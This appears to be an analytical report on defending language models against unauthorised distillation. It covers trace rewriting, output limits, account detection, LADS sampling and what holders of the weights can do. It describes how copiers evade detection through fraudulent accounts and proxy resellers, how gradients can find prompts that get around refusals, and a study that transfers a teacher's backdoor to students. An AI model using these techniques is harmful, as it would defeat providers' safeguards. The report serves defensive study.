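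More queries help. With the inverter trained on R1, 15,000 queries raised Qwen's score on MATH500 to 80.8%. Queries are also inexpensive, at $173.28 for 10,000. The method failed for programming, where Qwen scored 28.9% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, both before and after training.

Withholding summaries makes the hidden reasoning harder to reconstruct. When R1 was the target and the inverter came from small R1, training Qwen on reconstructions made with summaries gave about half the JEEBench improvement that R1's real reasoning gave. Reconstructions made without summaries gave less than a tenth of it. Withholding summaries reduced the improvement less when the inverter was trained on R1. Turning summaries off by default doesn't provide this protection, because a copier can turn them on.

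Later work moves further from recovering the original reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026) keeps a strong teacher's answer and writes new reasoning in the style of the student's own model family. *RECAST* (2026) works with services that return only answers. Reasoning written after the answer is known can become a justification rather than a way of finding the answer. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues tested this by generating reasoning with and without the answer in view, on matched problems and with identical training. According to *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), they found that telling a model to justify a given answer can make its reasoning worse for distillation.

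### Rewriting the reasoning instead of hiding it

A provider could instead show customers reasoning that they can read but that teaches a student model little. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a 7-billion-parameter teacher solve each problem normally and a second model rewrite the solution. They used a language model to propose instructions for the rewriter, trained small test students on the rewritten solutions, and kept the instruction that lowered the students' scores most. That instruction was to use dense, formal, technical language that a non-specialist would struggle to follow.

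The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths problems that Nie and colleagues also used.

| Student | Original reasoning | Rewritten reasoning | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

The largest drop is 61.3 percentage points. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriter, a model with about 120 billion parameters, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model wouldn't have a much stronger one to use as the rewriter. When Ma and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter teacher as its own rewriter, its accuracy slipped to 88.1% and the Llama-3.2-3B student scored 30.2%, so the defence still worked but less well.

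Ma and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones. Antidistillation sampling steers the teacher towards tokens that are bad for a student's training, and DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer for the same purpose. Both reduced the teacher's accuracy and often produced unnatural or repetitive text. A language model rated the quality of the rewritten solutions at 3.83 out of 5, close to 4.01 for the originals and well above 2.71 and 2.40 for the earlier methods. People did not rate the solutions, and they might be less forgiving of text written to be obscure.

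Ma and colleagues chose their paraphrasing instruction for the damage it did to students, while Jiang only tried to reword the answers correctly. This difference may explain why Jiang found that paraphrasing does nothing. Asking the teacher to write obscurely from the start also had almost no effect, leaving the student within 3% of its normal accuracy.

On GSM8K, the student models learned even less from final answers alone than from rewritten reasoning, so hiding the reasoning entirely protected better than rewriting it. Rewriting does give customers some explanation, but they may find it hard to follow, and the provider has to pay for a second model to process every answer.

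Copiers may also be able to undo the rewriting. Ma and colleagues tried paraphrasing the solutions with a program and, separately, using a training method that gives more weight to important steps. Both made the students worse. But a copier could ask a strong language model to turn the jargon back into plain steps, or discard the rewritten reasoning and build a substitute from the answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that Trace Inversion can ignore the displayed reasoning as long as the answers are correct. Neither group tested Trace Inversion against the rewriting.

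TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reports that Google has real-time defences intended to make student models perform worse.

Rewriting can also mark a copy instead of making it worse. Ma and colleagues hid an arbitrary pair of terms, such as "x137 = 666", in 10% of the solutions. A student model trained on these solutions tends to complete the pair when given the first half, and a model without that training almost never does. With 20 test queries, this identified at least 99% of copies, with false alarms in at most 2% of trials. The mark doesn't reduce what the copier gains, and the provider can check a suspected copy only if it can prompt that model.

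## Why output limits depend on control of access

A provider hides scores, cuts answers short and rewrites reasoning on its own servers, just before it sends an answer. These limits protect a model only if customers have no other way to reach it and the provider decides what each answer contains. The provider also has to tell its customers apart well enough to limit how much each one collects.

The weights of a closed model stay on guarded servers, but the developer often isn't the only company running them. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or answers with the developer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the developer may then see little or nothing of the customer's activity. An output limit has to hold on every platform that serves the model, and it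 fails completely once anyone can download the weights.

Providers also only partly control what answers contain, because customers choose the questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. This text isn't Claude's hidden reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments with reconstructed reasoning suggest that a student model can learn from a substitute.

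Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric. In reinforcement learning, a student model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The teacher only has to supply the ratings. Since a rating can be a single number, the provider has nothing to shorten and no reasoning to remove. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related method in which copiers submit another model's reasoning and ask for criticism and improvements.

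None of these methods needs token probabilities. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that there is no evidence of distillers obtaining token probabilities or full hidden reasoning from commercial services. Panfilov and colleagues have since shown, in a research exercise, that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning. The point about token probabilities still stands, since the best-documented copying campaigns worked with text.

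### Millions of exchanges, thousands of accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports a similar accusation against Alibaba, which Anthropic made in a letter dated 10 June.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account |
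|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | Unknown |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | "Hundreds" | About 4,000 to 17,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | Unknown |
| These three together | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Under 700 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |

Seven hundred exchanges is not a lot for a regular customer. Anthropic didn't give the length of the first three campaigns, but it dates Alibaba's from 22 April to 5 June, or 45 days. Alibaba's accounts therefore averaged about 26 exchanges a day each, which a programmer who works with Claude could easily exceed. A cap of ten exchanges per account per day would have annoyed many customers, and Alibaba could have kept up the same pace by using 64,000 accounts instead of 25,000.

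The number of exchanges per account varied widely around that average, though. Moonshot's accounts must have made thousands of exchanges each, so a cap aimed at very heavy users might have slowed that campaign. It would have done much less against the other 23,000 or so accounts, which averaged fewer than 600 exchanges each.

Someone with a narrower aim needs far fewer accounts to copy a model. Jiang trained a student model on 10,000 answers, as did Zhang and colleagues. A copier could collect that many with 15 accounts, at 700 answers per account.

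Anthropic made these counts from activity it detected on its own service. The company says it identified each culprit with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with supporting observations from other companies. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Its post doesn't include the records an outsider would need to check these claims.

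### Where copiers get their accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so there is a large market for getting around the ban. Resellers known as transfer stations buy accounts or create fake ones elsewhere, then pass customers' requests through them. CNAS found that two open-source programs, One-API and New-API, handle most of the practical work, including managing credentials, billing customers and spreading the traffic. Storefronts on the shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu sell the access, and the leading reseller of Claude has made more than 50,000 sales. One transfer station, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses.

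Requests from the resellers' other customers help hide the copying. Anthropic describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Legal intermediaries can also hide copiers. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter may send requests under their own credentials and divide them among several hosts, so no host sees the whole pattern of a copier's requests. If such a service became strict about copying, a copier could run similar open-source software, such as LiteLLM, on its own machines.

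*Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes central systems that send each request through whichever provider or account has quota left, which lets them work around usage caps. The operators also react quickly: when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

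### How providers look for copying

CNAS sorts the available clues into four kinds: what a prompt contains, who appears to have sent it, where it came from, and how the account behaves over time. Transfer stations can fake the identity with bought credentials and the location with rented servers, and they can hide the behaviour by mixing it with other people's traffic. They can't hide the prompt, because the model has to process it to respond.

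A single prompt is weak evidence of copying, however. In Anthropic's example, a user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning, and many honest customers write similar prompts. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The Frontier Model Forum says that every copying method it describes also has harmless uses.

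Providers therefore combine several defences. They check customers' identities at sign-up, watch for unusual network and usage patterns, run classifiers on prompts and search old logs for abuse. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect prompts designed to draw out a model's reasoning, and others to detect groups of accounts acting together. It has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most often.

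Output limits make each answer less useful to a copier, while identity checks make each account more expensive and detection shortens the time it can be used. Hiding the reasoning also helps detection, because it forces a copier to use the unusual prompts that Anthropic's classifiers look for. But detection can be slow. Anthropic counted 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's campaign, even though it caught the campaign while it was still running.

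Providers could catch more extraction campaigns if they shared what they detect, since a campaign that looks small to each of them might be large in total. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies. CNAS reports that uncertainty about competition law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law on customers' data, slows such sharing. It proposes a shared database of hashes, short codes that companies compute from suspicious prompts to find matches without revealing the text. An ordinary hash changes completely if the copier changes one word, so the database would need approximate matching to catch the variations that Anthropic describes.

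### Altering answers for suspected copiers

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models. The agencies recommend better detection, more information sharing between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers.

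To detect copying, the U.S. agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately hit their maximum usage and for subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large business. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a provider might alter its answers to suspects by reducing the depth of the reasoning, taking a different but correct route to the answer, or varying the style. The agencies advise against telling the suspects, who could then switch accounts, but they want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

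This official recommendation supports Caliber's approach of adding noise only for accounts the provider suspects. Ordinary paraphrasing hardly affected the student models in Jiang's tests, so the gentler alterations may achieve little unless the provider chooses them for the damage they do to student models, as Ma and colleagues did.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that customers wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers with no way of knowing it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) adds that heavy business use produces some of the same signals as copying.

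A detector meant to catch people copying the model could wrongly flag many honest customers, because fraudulent accounts are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 copiers and almost 100,000 honest customers.

Secrecy may also hide countermeasures better from honest customers than from copiers. According to the agencies, the accused companies run quality checks designed to detect them. A copier with thousands of accounts can send the same questions through old and new ones and compare the answers, which a customer with one account can't do and has little reason to try.

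### Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against copiers who use many accounts, and the provider doesn't have to decide who is suspicious. The method, LADS, leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only the random numbers that the serving software uses to pick tokens.

One way to pick a token at random is to draw a number between 0 and 1. In the example "The cat sat on the", a number below 0.644 gives "mat", one between 0.644 and 0.881 gives "sofa", one between 0.881 and 0.968 gives "floor", and anything higher gives "moon". Normally, each request gets a new draw, so if 1,000 accounts each ask once, together they receive a mixture of all four answers.

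With LADS, the provider calculates the draw from a secret key, the topic of the question, and the number of questions the account has already asked on that topic. All 1,000 accounts are asking their first question on the topic, so they all get the same draw. If it is 0.7, they all receive "sofa".

A customer with a single account won't notice any difference, because each repeated request gets a new draw and the answers vary with the usual probabilities. Someone copying the model who sends the same request ten times from each of 1,000 accounts gets only ten different draws instead of 10,000.

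To identify topics, the provider converts each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and assigns the prompt to the nearest of many fixed points. Prompts assigned to the same point form a bucket. The provider counts each account's earlier requests in each bucket and uses the bucket and the count to set the random draws for the whole answer.

Diao and colleagues analyse how this affects a copier with K accounts that each make T requests. They look at the gap between a student's average error on the collected examples and its error on new ones. In the simplest case, where the model produces samples without prompts, the upper limit on this gap normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). With LADS it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, because extra accounts add nothing. With 50 accounts, LADS makes the limit about seven times higher.

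When there are prompts, the limit depends on N, the number of buckets that the copier's questions fall into:

limit ≈ C / √(NT) + error from grouping different questions together

C is a constant. The defence should work best when N is much smaller than K, meaning that many accounts ask about few topics. A higher upper limit on a student's error doesn't prove that the student will do worse, though Diao and colleagues argue that such limits are usually close to the real error.

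They also tested the method by training student models on answers from a large Qwen model. They worded each question in ten ways and gave prompts in the same bucket the same random seed 70% of the time, to imitate imperfect sorting. The table shows percentage scores on two maths tests, GSM8K and MATH, and on the programming test HumanEval.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | LADS | Share of gain kept |
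|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 64% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 74% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 81% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 56% |

(In their text, Diao and colleagues give smaller gains for GSM8K under LADS, which don't match the accuracies in their own table.)

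Every student learned less under LADS but still kept more than half of its gain. The programming result is the least certain, because the two trained students differ by only 11 problems. Still, a defence that has no downside for single-account customers can be worth using even if it doesn't block all copying.

An experiment with image generators suggests that the defence's effect depends on how closely the accounts' random numbers match. The copier used 50 accounts to collect a million images. Diao and colleagues measured the statistical distance between the student model's images and real photographs, where a lower distance means better images. The distance was 8.5 without the defence and 29.8 when the provider sorted every request correctly and the accounts shared all their random noise. It was 21.1 when the provider sorted 90% of requests correctly and the accounts shared 90% of their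 noise. When both figures were 70%, the distance was 9.2, so the images were only slightly worse than with no defence.

The language tests also favour LADS because the copier asks ten versions of every question. There were roughly as many buckets as different maths problems, so the defence mainly reduced the variety among answers to the same problem. A copier who asks 10,000 different questions once each would lose much less. Two unrelated questions might share a seed, but Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the questions can outweigh the shared randomness.

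Even a copier who wants several answers to each question could send ten reworded versions of it through one account, where each gets its own draw. Ten similar requests wouldn't look suspicious. Diao and colleagues mention this tactic but suggest it would be difficult, because the copier would first have to work out the provider's buckets. That seems too optimistic, because someone who has reworded a question already knows which versions belong together. The tactic would be harder for a copier who buys access from a transfer station and can't choose which account carries each request.

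"Lossless" describes only the answers a single account receives, so an academic group that tests a model through many accounts would get less varied answers. Diao and colleagues recommend giving such groups separate access. LADS also doesn't protect logprobs, because the model computes them before the random draw.

### How much copying explains

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. The Chinese embassy called an earlier US statement, from April 2026, "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. eSecurity Planet reported that after the September advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

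The ministry is right that the technique is common, and the US agencies say so too. Sokhansanj notes that Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. The researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that people should call the Chinese companies' conduct jailbreaking or abuse, because calling it "distillation" damages the reputation of a standard method that open-model developers rely on.

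The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' development. They also say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek took from American models, but they don't estimate what that data was worth.

Some of the dates in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Neither could have contributed to the original R1, which came out in January 2025, although they could have contributed to later versions of V3. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

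CNAS argues that the amount of text was large enough to matter. It cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples. A third of the copied text would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times as much, although CNAS says it would be larger "by orders of magnitude". DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges. At the same number of tokens per exchange, these come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset.

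Sokhansanj draws a similar conclusion from the same figures. DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet its models are among China's best, so copying may not explain why some developers are stronger than others. This is a fair point about Claude, but Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and the US agencies say DeepSeek copied 12 models from four American companies.

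CNAS also reasons that competitive companies wouldn't put so much effort into copying unless it was worthwhile. That suggests the answers are worth more than they cost to collect, which could be true even if they contribute only modestly to a finished model. Its other evidence includes Epoch AI tests in which distillation improved scores on particular benchmarks, and remarks by Chinese researchers about relying on shortcuts.

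Measuring the effect of the copied text directly would require training the same large model twice, with and without that text, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, possibly because those skills are easier to copy. CNAS concedes that Chinese companies putting their limited computing power into the most useful skills would explain the pattern equally well.

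Sokhansanj wants the US government to study how much distillation contributes before restricting it, and to concentrate on fraudulent access in the meantime. In Sokhansanj's analysis of existing law, breaking a provider's terms of service isn't usually enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, but using false accounts to get back in after a ban might be. A trade-secret claim would be difficult because anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. Sokhansanj thinks the case would be different if copiers obtained token probabilities or full hidden reasoning, so withholding them could help a provider in court even where it does little to stop a student model from learning.

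## What changes when the attacker holds the weights

Output limits protect a model from people who can only query it through its provider. Someone who holds the weights can run the model themselves, so the limits don't affect what they can learn. Better-designed limits wouldn't help, because all such limits act outside the model.

### The post-processing argument

Let *x* be a prompt and *f(x)* everything the model computes from it, including the logits at every position, the reasoning and the complete answer. An output limit is an extra step, *D*, that the provider carries out on its own machines after the model has run. *D* might keep the two highest logprobs, cut the text at 512 tokens or delete the reasoning. The customer receives

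D(f(x))

and has to infer everything else from that.

Someone with the weights can compute *f(x)* without applying *D*. If they know what *D* does, they can also apply it themselves and see exactly what a customer would see, so any attack that works on the customer's view works for them too. But a customer can't run every attack a weight holder can, because *D* discards information. For example, if *D* keeps only the top two predictions for "The cat sat on the", only the weight holder can see how the hidden probability is divided between "floor" and "moon".

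Even ordinary sampling hides information, since the serving software draws one token and shows the customer nothing about the others. Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling, which gives many accounts the same random draws, works only because the provider makes the draws. Someone with the weights can make their own draws or read the probabilities directly.

The argument assumes that *D* does not change the weights. If a developer retrains the model so that its raw answers are harder to learn from, the retraining changes *f* itself, and an attacker who holds the weights has the changed model.

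It also assumes that the weight holder can run *f*, which takes the right software and enough hardware. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger of the two open-weight reasoning models it announced runs on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller needs only 16 GB. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, would take up 500 GB and need at least seven 80 GB GPUs. That is expensive for a hobbyist but not for a company that trains its own models.

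### Each defence from both sides

| Defence | What the API customer sees | What the weight holder computes |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld logits | The chosen token, "mat" | All four logits: 2, 1, 0 and −1 |
| Top-K truncation, K = 2 | Logprobs for "mat" and "sofa" | Logprobs for every token |
| Noise | Altered scores, or answers based on them | The scores before the noise |
| Length cap | The first 512 tokens, for example | The answer up to its natural end |
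| Hidden reasoning | The answer, perhaps with a summary | The full reasoning, with scores for every token in it |
| Rate limit | A fixed number of answers per minute or day | As many answers as their hardware can produce |
| Account ban | Nothing, until they get another account | The same as before |

Rate limits and bans restrict which requests the provider will run, not what it does to *f(x)* afterward. They fail because the weight holder doesn't send the provider any requests.

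Through an API that returns five logprobs per query, the logit-bias method of Carlini and colleagues takes about 25,000 queries to rebuild one list of 100,000 logits. With 20 logprobs per query, it would take about 5,300. An attacker who holds the weights needs only one forward pass (a single run of the prompt through the network), because the last layer computes every logit.

The gap grows with the length of the text, because a transformer can compute the logits at every position of an existing text in one forward pass. Getting the full list of logits at each position of a particular 500-token text would take one pass with the weights, or 12.5 million queries without them, at four logits per query. Carlini and colleagues' more efficient version of the attack wouldn't help, because it collects logits while the model repeats a single token.

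Secret keys don't help against an attacker who holds the weights. Boyle and colleagues' defence generates noise from the hidden vector and a secret key, so an API customer can't remove the noise by repeating the prompt. An attacker with the weights but not the key can stop the computation before the step that adds the noise.

Some limits also require the provider to keep records. Carlini and colleagues considered capping the number of logit-bias queries about any one prompt, so that nobody could collect enough logits to measure the hidden dimension. Because an attacker could divide the queries among accounts, the provider would have to count them across all customers, which Carlini and colleagues warned could create significant privacy risks. An attacker who holds the weights can run the model on their own computer, where the provider can't count queries.

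### What white-box access adds

An attacker who holds the weights gets more than the outputs an API withholds. They can read the hidden vector after every layer (36 layers in gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models). An API customer can at best infer the last of these vectors, and only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix.

An attacker who holds the weights can also use a standard training library to compute exact gradients, which measure how the output would change if each weight, or each number in the model's internal representation of the prompt, changed slightly. The attacker can use these gradients to search for prompts that get around the model's refusals. An API customer can't even estimate the gradients by making tiny changes to the input, because a prompt consists of whole tokens.

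Gradients also make fine-tuning possible. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might, using biology and cybersecurity data to produce versions that wouldn't refuse dangerous requests. These versions didn't reach the level that OpenAI classifies as high capability, which helped it decide to release the model. An API provider that offers fine-tuning can inspect and reject a customer's training data, but a developer can't do this once the weights are public.

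Finally, the developer cannot see the weight holder's queries, so it cannot screen them with classifiers, as Anthropic does to spot suspicious prompts. It also has no account to close. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that it cannot add safeguards or revoke access after release.

### Nothing left to extract

An attacker who holds the weights doesn't need parameter extraction, because the parameters are already in the file. Carlini and colleagues used up to 20 million queries to recover the last layer of OpenAI's ada model, and even then they obtained its weight matrix W multiplied by an unknown matrix G. An attacker with the file can read W directly and get the hidden dimension by counting its columns.

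Low-precision storage illustrates the difference. Many large models store each weight in 4 or 8 bits. Carlini and colleagues suggested that an attacker might use this to determine G, because only one of the infinitely many possible versions of W would fit the coarse format. Finding that version is NP-hard in general. OpenAI distributes gpt-oss in a 4-bit format, and anyone who downloads it can read the weights without solving that problem.

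OpenAI also chose which products' architecture to keep secret. It kept the hidden dimensions of its gpt-3.5-turbo models secret, but in August 2025 it published the number of layers, total parameters, active parameters and experts (the sub-networks a mixture-of-experts model chooses among) for both gpt-oss models.

The weights don't include the training data, the code or the records of failed experiments, so an attacker with the weights can run and modify the model but may be unable to train its successor.

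### Distillation from the inside

An attacker who has the weights can copy the file to get the model's abilities. Distillation is still useful for making a smaller, cheaper model or moving a skill into a model with a different design. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between authorised distillation, which may use the teacher's probabilities and internal activations, and adversarial distillation, which often relies only on the teacher's outputs. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists output probabilities, hidden states and attention scores (numbers that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones) among the things a student can learn to match. None of the three is fully available from a closed model such as GPT-5.

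A student model learns more from each token when it is trained on the teacher's logits. But the teacher's text is sampled from the probabilities those logits define, so training on enough of it leads towards the same result.

Experiments give conflicting results on how much access to logits matters. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) compares students trained on a teacher's text with students trained on its logits. The researchers gave each teacher a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, and measured how much of it the student picked up. A score near zero means the student picked up almost none of it.

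| Student | No teacher | Text only | Logits | Share of the effect from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.013 | 0.398 | 0.513 | 77% |
| Llama | 0.030 | 0.108 | 0.190 | 49% |

The text-only student scored lower in all six pairs of runs, and the difference was statistically clear in five. Logits therefore transferred more of the teacher's behaviour than text did, though text still transferred a lot. However, a backdoor is a rare behaviour, and the teacher's text may contain fewer traces of it than of the teacher's ordinary abilities.

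Nie and colleagues found that logits added little for school maths. A student trained on both the teacher's logits and its worked answers recovered 103% of the skill, compared with 96% for training on the answers alone. The accuracies were 45.7% and 43.0%, a difference too small to establish that the logits helped. Because training on the answers alone had already recovered almost all of the skill, this was also a poor test of what logits can do on a harder task.

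### Scoring the student's own work

The clearest advantage of having the weights is in on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains a simple version that uses only one score from the teacher for each token. The student's reward for a token is

reward = teacher's logprob − student's logprob

Suppose a student completes "The cat sat on the" with "moon" half the time and "mat" 30% of the time. The reward for "moon" is −3.440 + 0.693, or about −2.75, so training makes "moon" less likely. The reward for "mat" is −0.440 + 1.204, or about 0.76, so training makes it more likely.

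These scores can show where the student went wrong. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and ignored that the ice would melt. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning, but it didn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that followed from the earlier tokens. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong grade would have shown only that the attempt had failed.

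Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 400,000 worked answers, which brought its score on the AIME 2024 maths competition to 60%. The lab then compared two ways of raising the score to 70%. The table gives the additional computation each one needed, in arithmetic operations.

| Method | Teacher's computation | Student's computation |
|---|---|---|
| More worked answers (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
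| Teacher's scores on the student's text | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Scoring the student's text took about 30 times less computation in total, or about nine times less if the worked answers already exist and the teacher doesn't have to write them.

That comparison probably overstates the advantage of on-policy distillation. The researchers never ran the first method to 70%, but estimated from its earlier progress that it would need about 2 million answers. The worked answers also came from a different teacher than the scores did. The scores came from Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the base model the student started from, although the researchers counted the computation as if they had used a 32-billion-parameter teacher. An attacker whose student is unrelated to the teacher might save less, but even a much smaller saving would matter to someone training a large model.

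The method needs so little information that OpenAI's API could have supplied it with one query per text before the company stopped accepting echo and logprobs together. Without that combination, an attacker may need one query per token, and the API's list of top scores may omit the token the student chose. An attacker with the weights gets all the scores for a text from one forward pass.

Text-only training has another drawback for small students. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which concerns models that operate websites, points out that a teacher's text combines its decisions with its style. The student has to learn the teacher's phrasing along with which button to click. Scoring text that the student wrote should reduce this problem, because most of the phrasing is already the student's own.

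### How useful are hidden states?

Hidden states are most useful as a compact way to store logits. For Qwen3-8B, Khanbayov and Kurban calculate that the full list of logits at one position takes 303,872 bytes, while the final hidden vector takes 8,192. Multiplying that vector by W regenerates the whole list, so the copier can run the teacher once, save the vectors, and use them to train several students. They note that a black-box API rules this out because it provides neither the vectors nor W.

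One test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better. A student trained on stored hidden vectors reached 11.66, almost exactly the same as one that received the teacher's full logits during training. A student trained on the top 256 tokens reached 12.15. Hidden vectors had a less consistent advantage over longer lists of tokens, and the top 1,024 tokens gave better results for two of the five other pairs of models.

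Training a student to reproduce the teacher's hidden vectors directly worked very badly. In the same five comparisons, its perplexity ranged from about 685 to more than 244,000, while the students that used the vectors to regenerate logits stayed below 19. *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) notes that such methods often need a complicated scheme for matching the student's layers to the teacher's. An attacker with the weights can read every internal value, but not all of them are good training targets, though more careful versions of this method may do better.

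Since text alone can already transfer many skills, the main benefit of white-box access for distillation seems to be speed and lower cost.

### Could the limit ship with the model?

If a developer builds an output limit into the software that runs a published model, the user controls that software and can remove the limit or use another program. The software might return only the top five logprobs, or delete the reasoning before displaying an answer. OpenAI worked with the makers of several programs and services, including vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama, so that people could run gpt-oss in different ways. A restriction in one of them wouldn't affect the others.

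Hidden reasoning is particularly easy to restore. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, explains that reasoning is ordinary text that the model writes before its answer. In gpt-oss, special markers show where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, and separate software uses them to sort the text into two streams. Someone who skips that sorting step sees both the reasoning and the answer.

Under some settings, OpenAI's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. The customer can't read the reasoning because OpenAI keeps the key. Encryption wouldn't hide the reasoning if the model ran on the customer's own computer. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the computer would have to process the unencrypted reasoning to produce the answer.

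Encrypting the weights has the same problem. Even if a closed program decrypted them only while running, it would have to put usable numbers in memory, which the owner of an ordinary computer can read. If special hardware kept the owner out, the owner could run the model but wouldn't hold its weights in any useful sense, and the developer would again control access.

### Leaked and stolen models

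The same argument applies whether or not the weight holder had permission. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The models were restricted rather than fully closed, but the leak had the same effect as a leak from an API company would. People Meta had never approved could compute every logit and fine-tune the models, and Meta couldn't switch off their copies.

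A theft may affect fewer people than a public leak. If one group steals a closed model's weights and keeps them private, the provider's output limits no longer constrain that group but still constrain everyone else, so the provider would have good reason to keep the limits. The limits would also still protect later models whose weights the thief doesn't have, although the thief could use the stolen model as a starting point for copying those models.

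### Private versions of public models

Many companies take an open model, fine-tune it on their own data, and sell access to the result without publishing the new weights. Anyone can download the base model, so these companies' output limits protect only what the fine-tuning changed.

Nie and colleagues calculated how much an attacker can learn about the hidden logits from the base model. They assumed that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than a chosen amount, ρ. A hidden token's logit is then at most the lowest visible logit or its base-model logit plus ρ, whichever is smaller.

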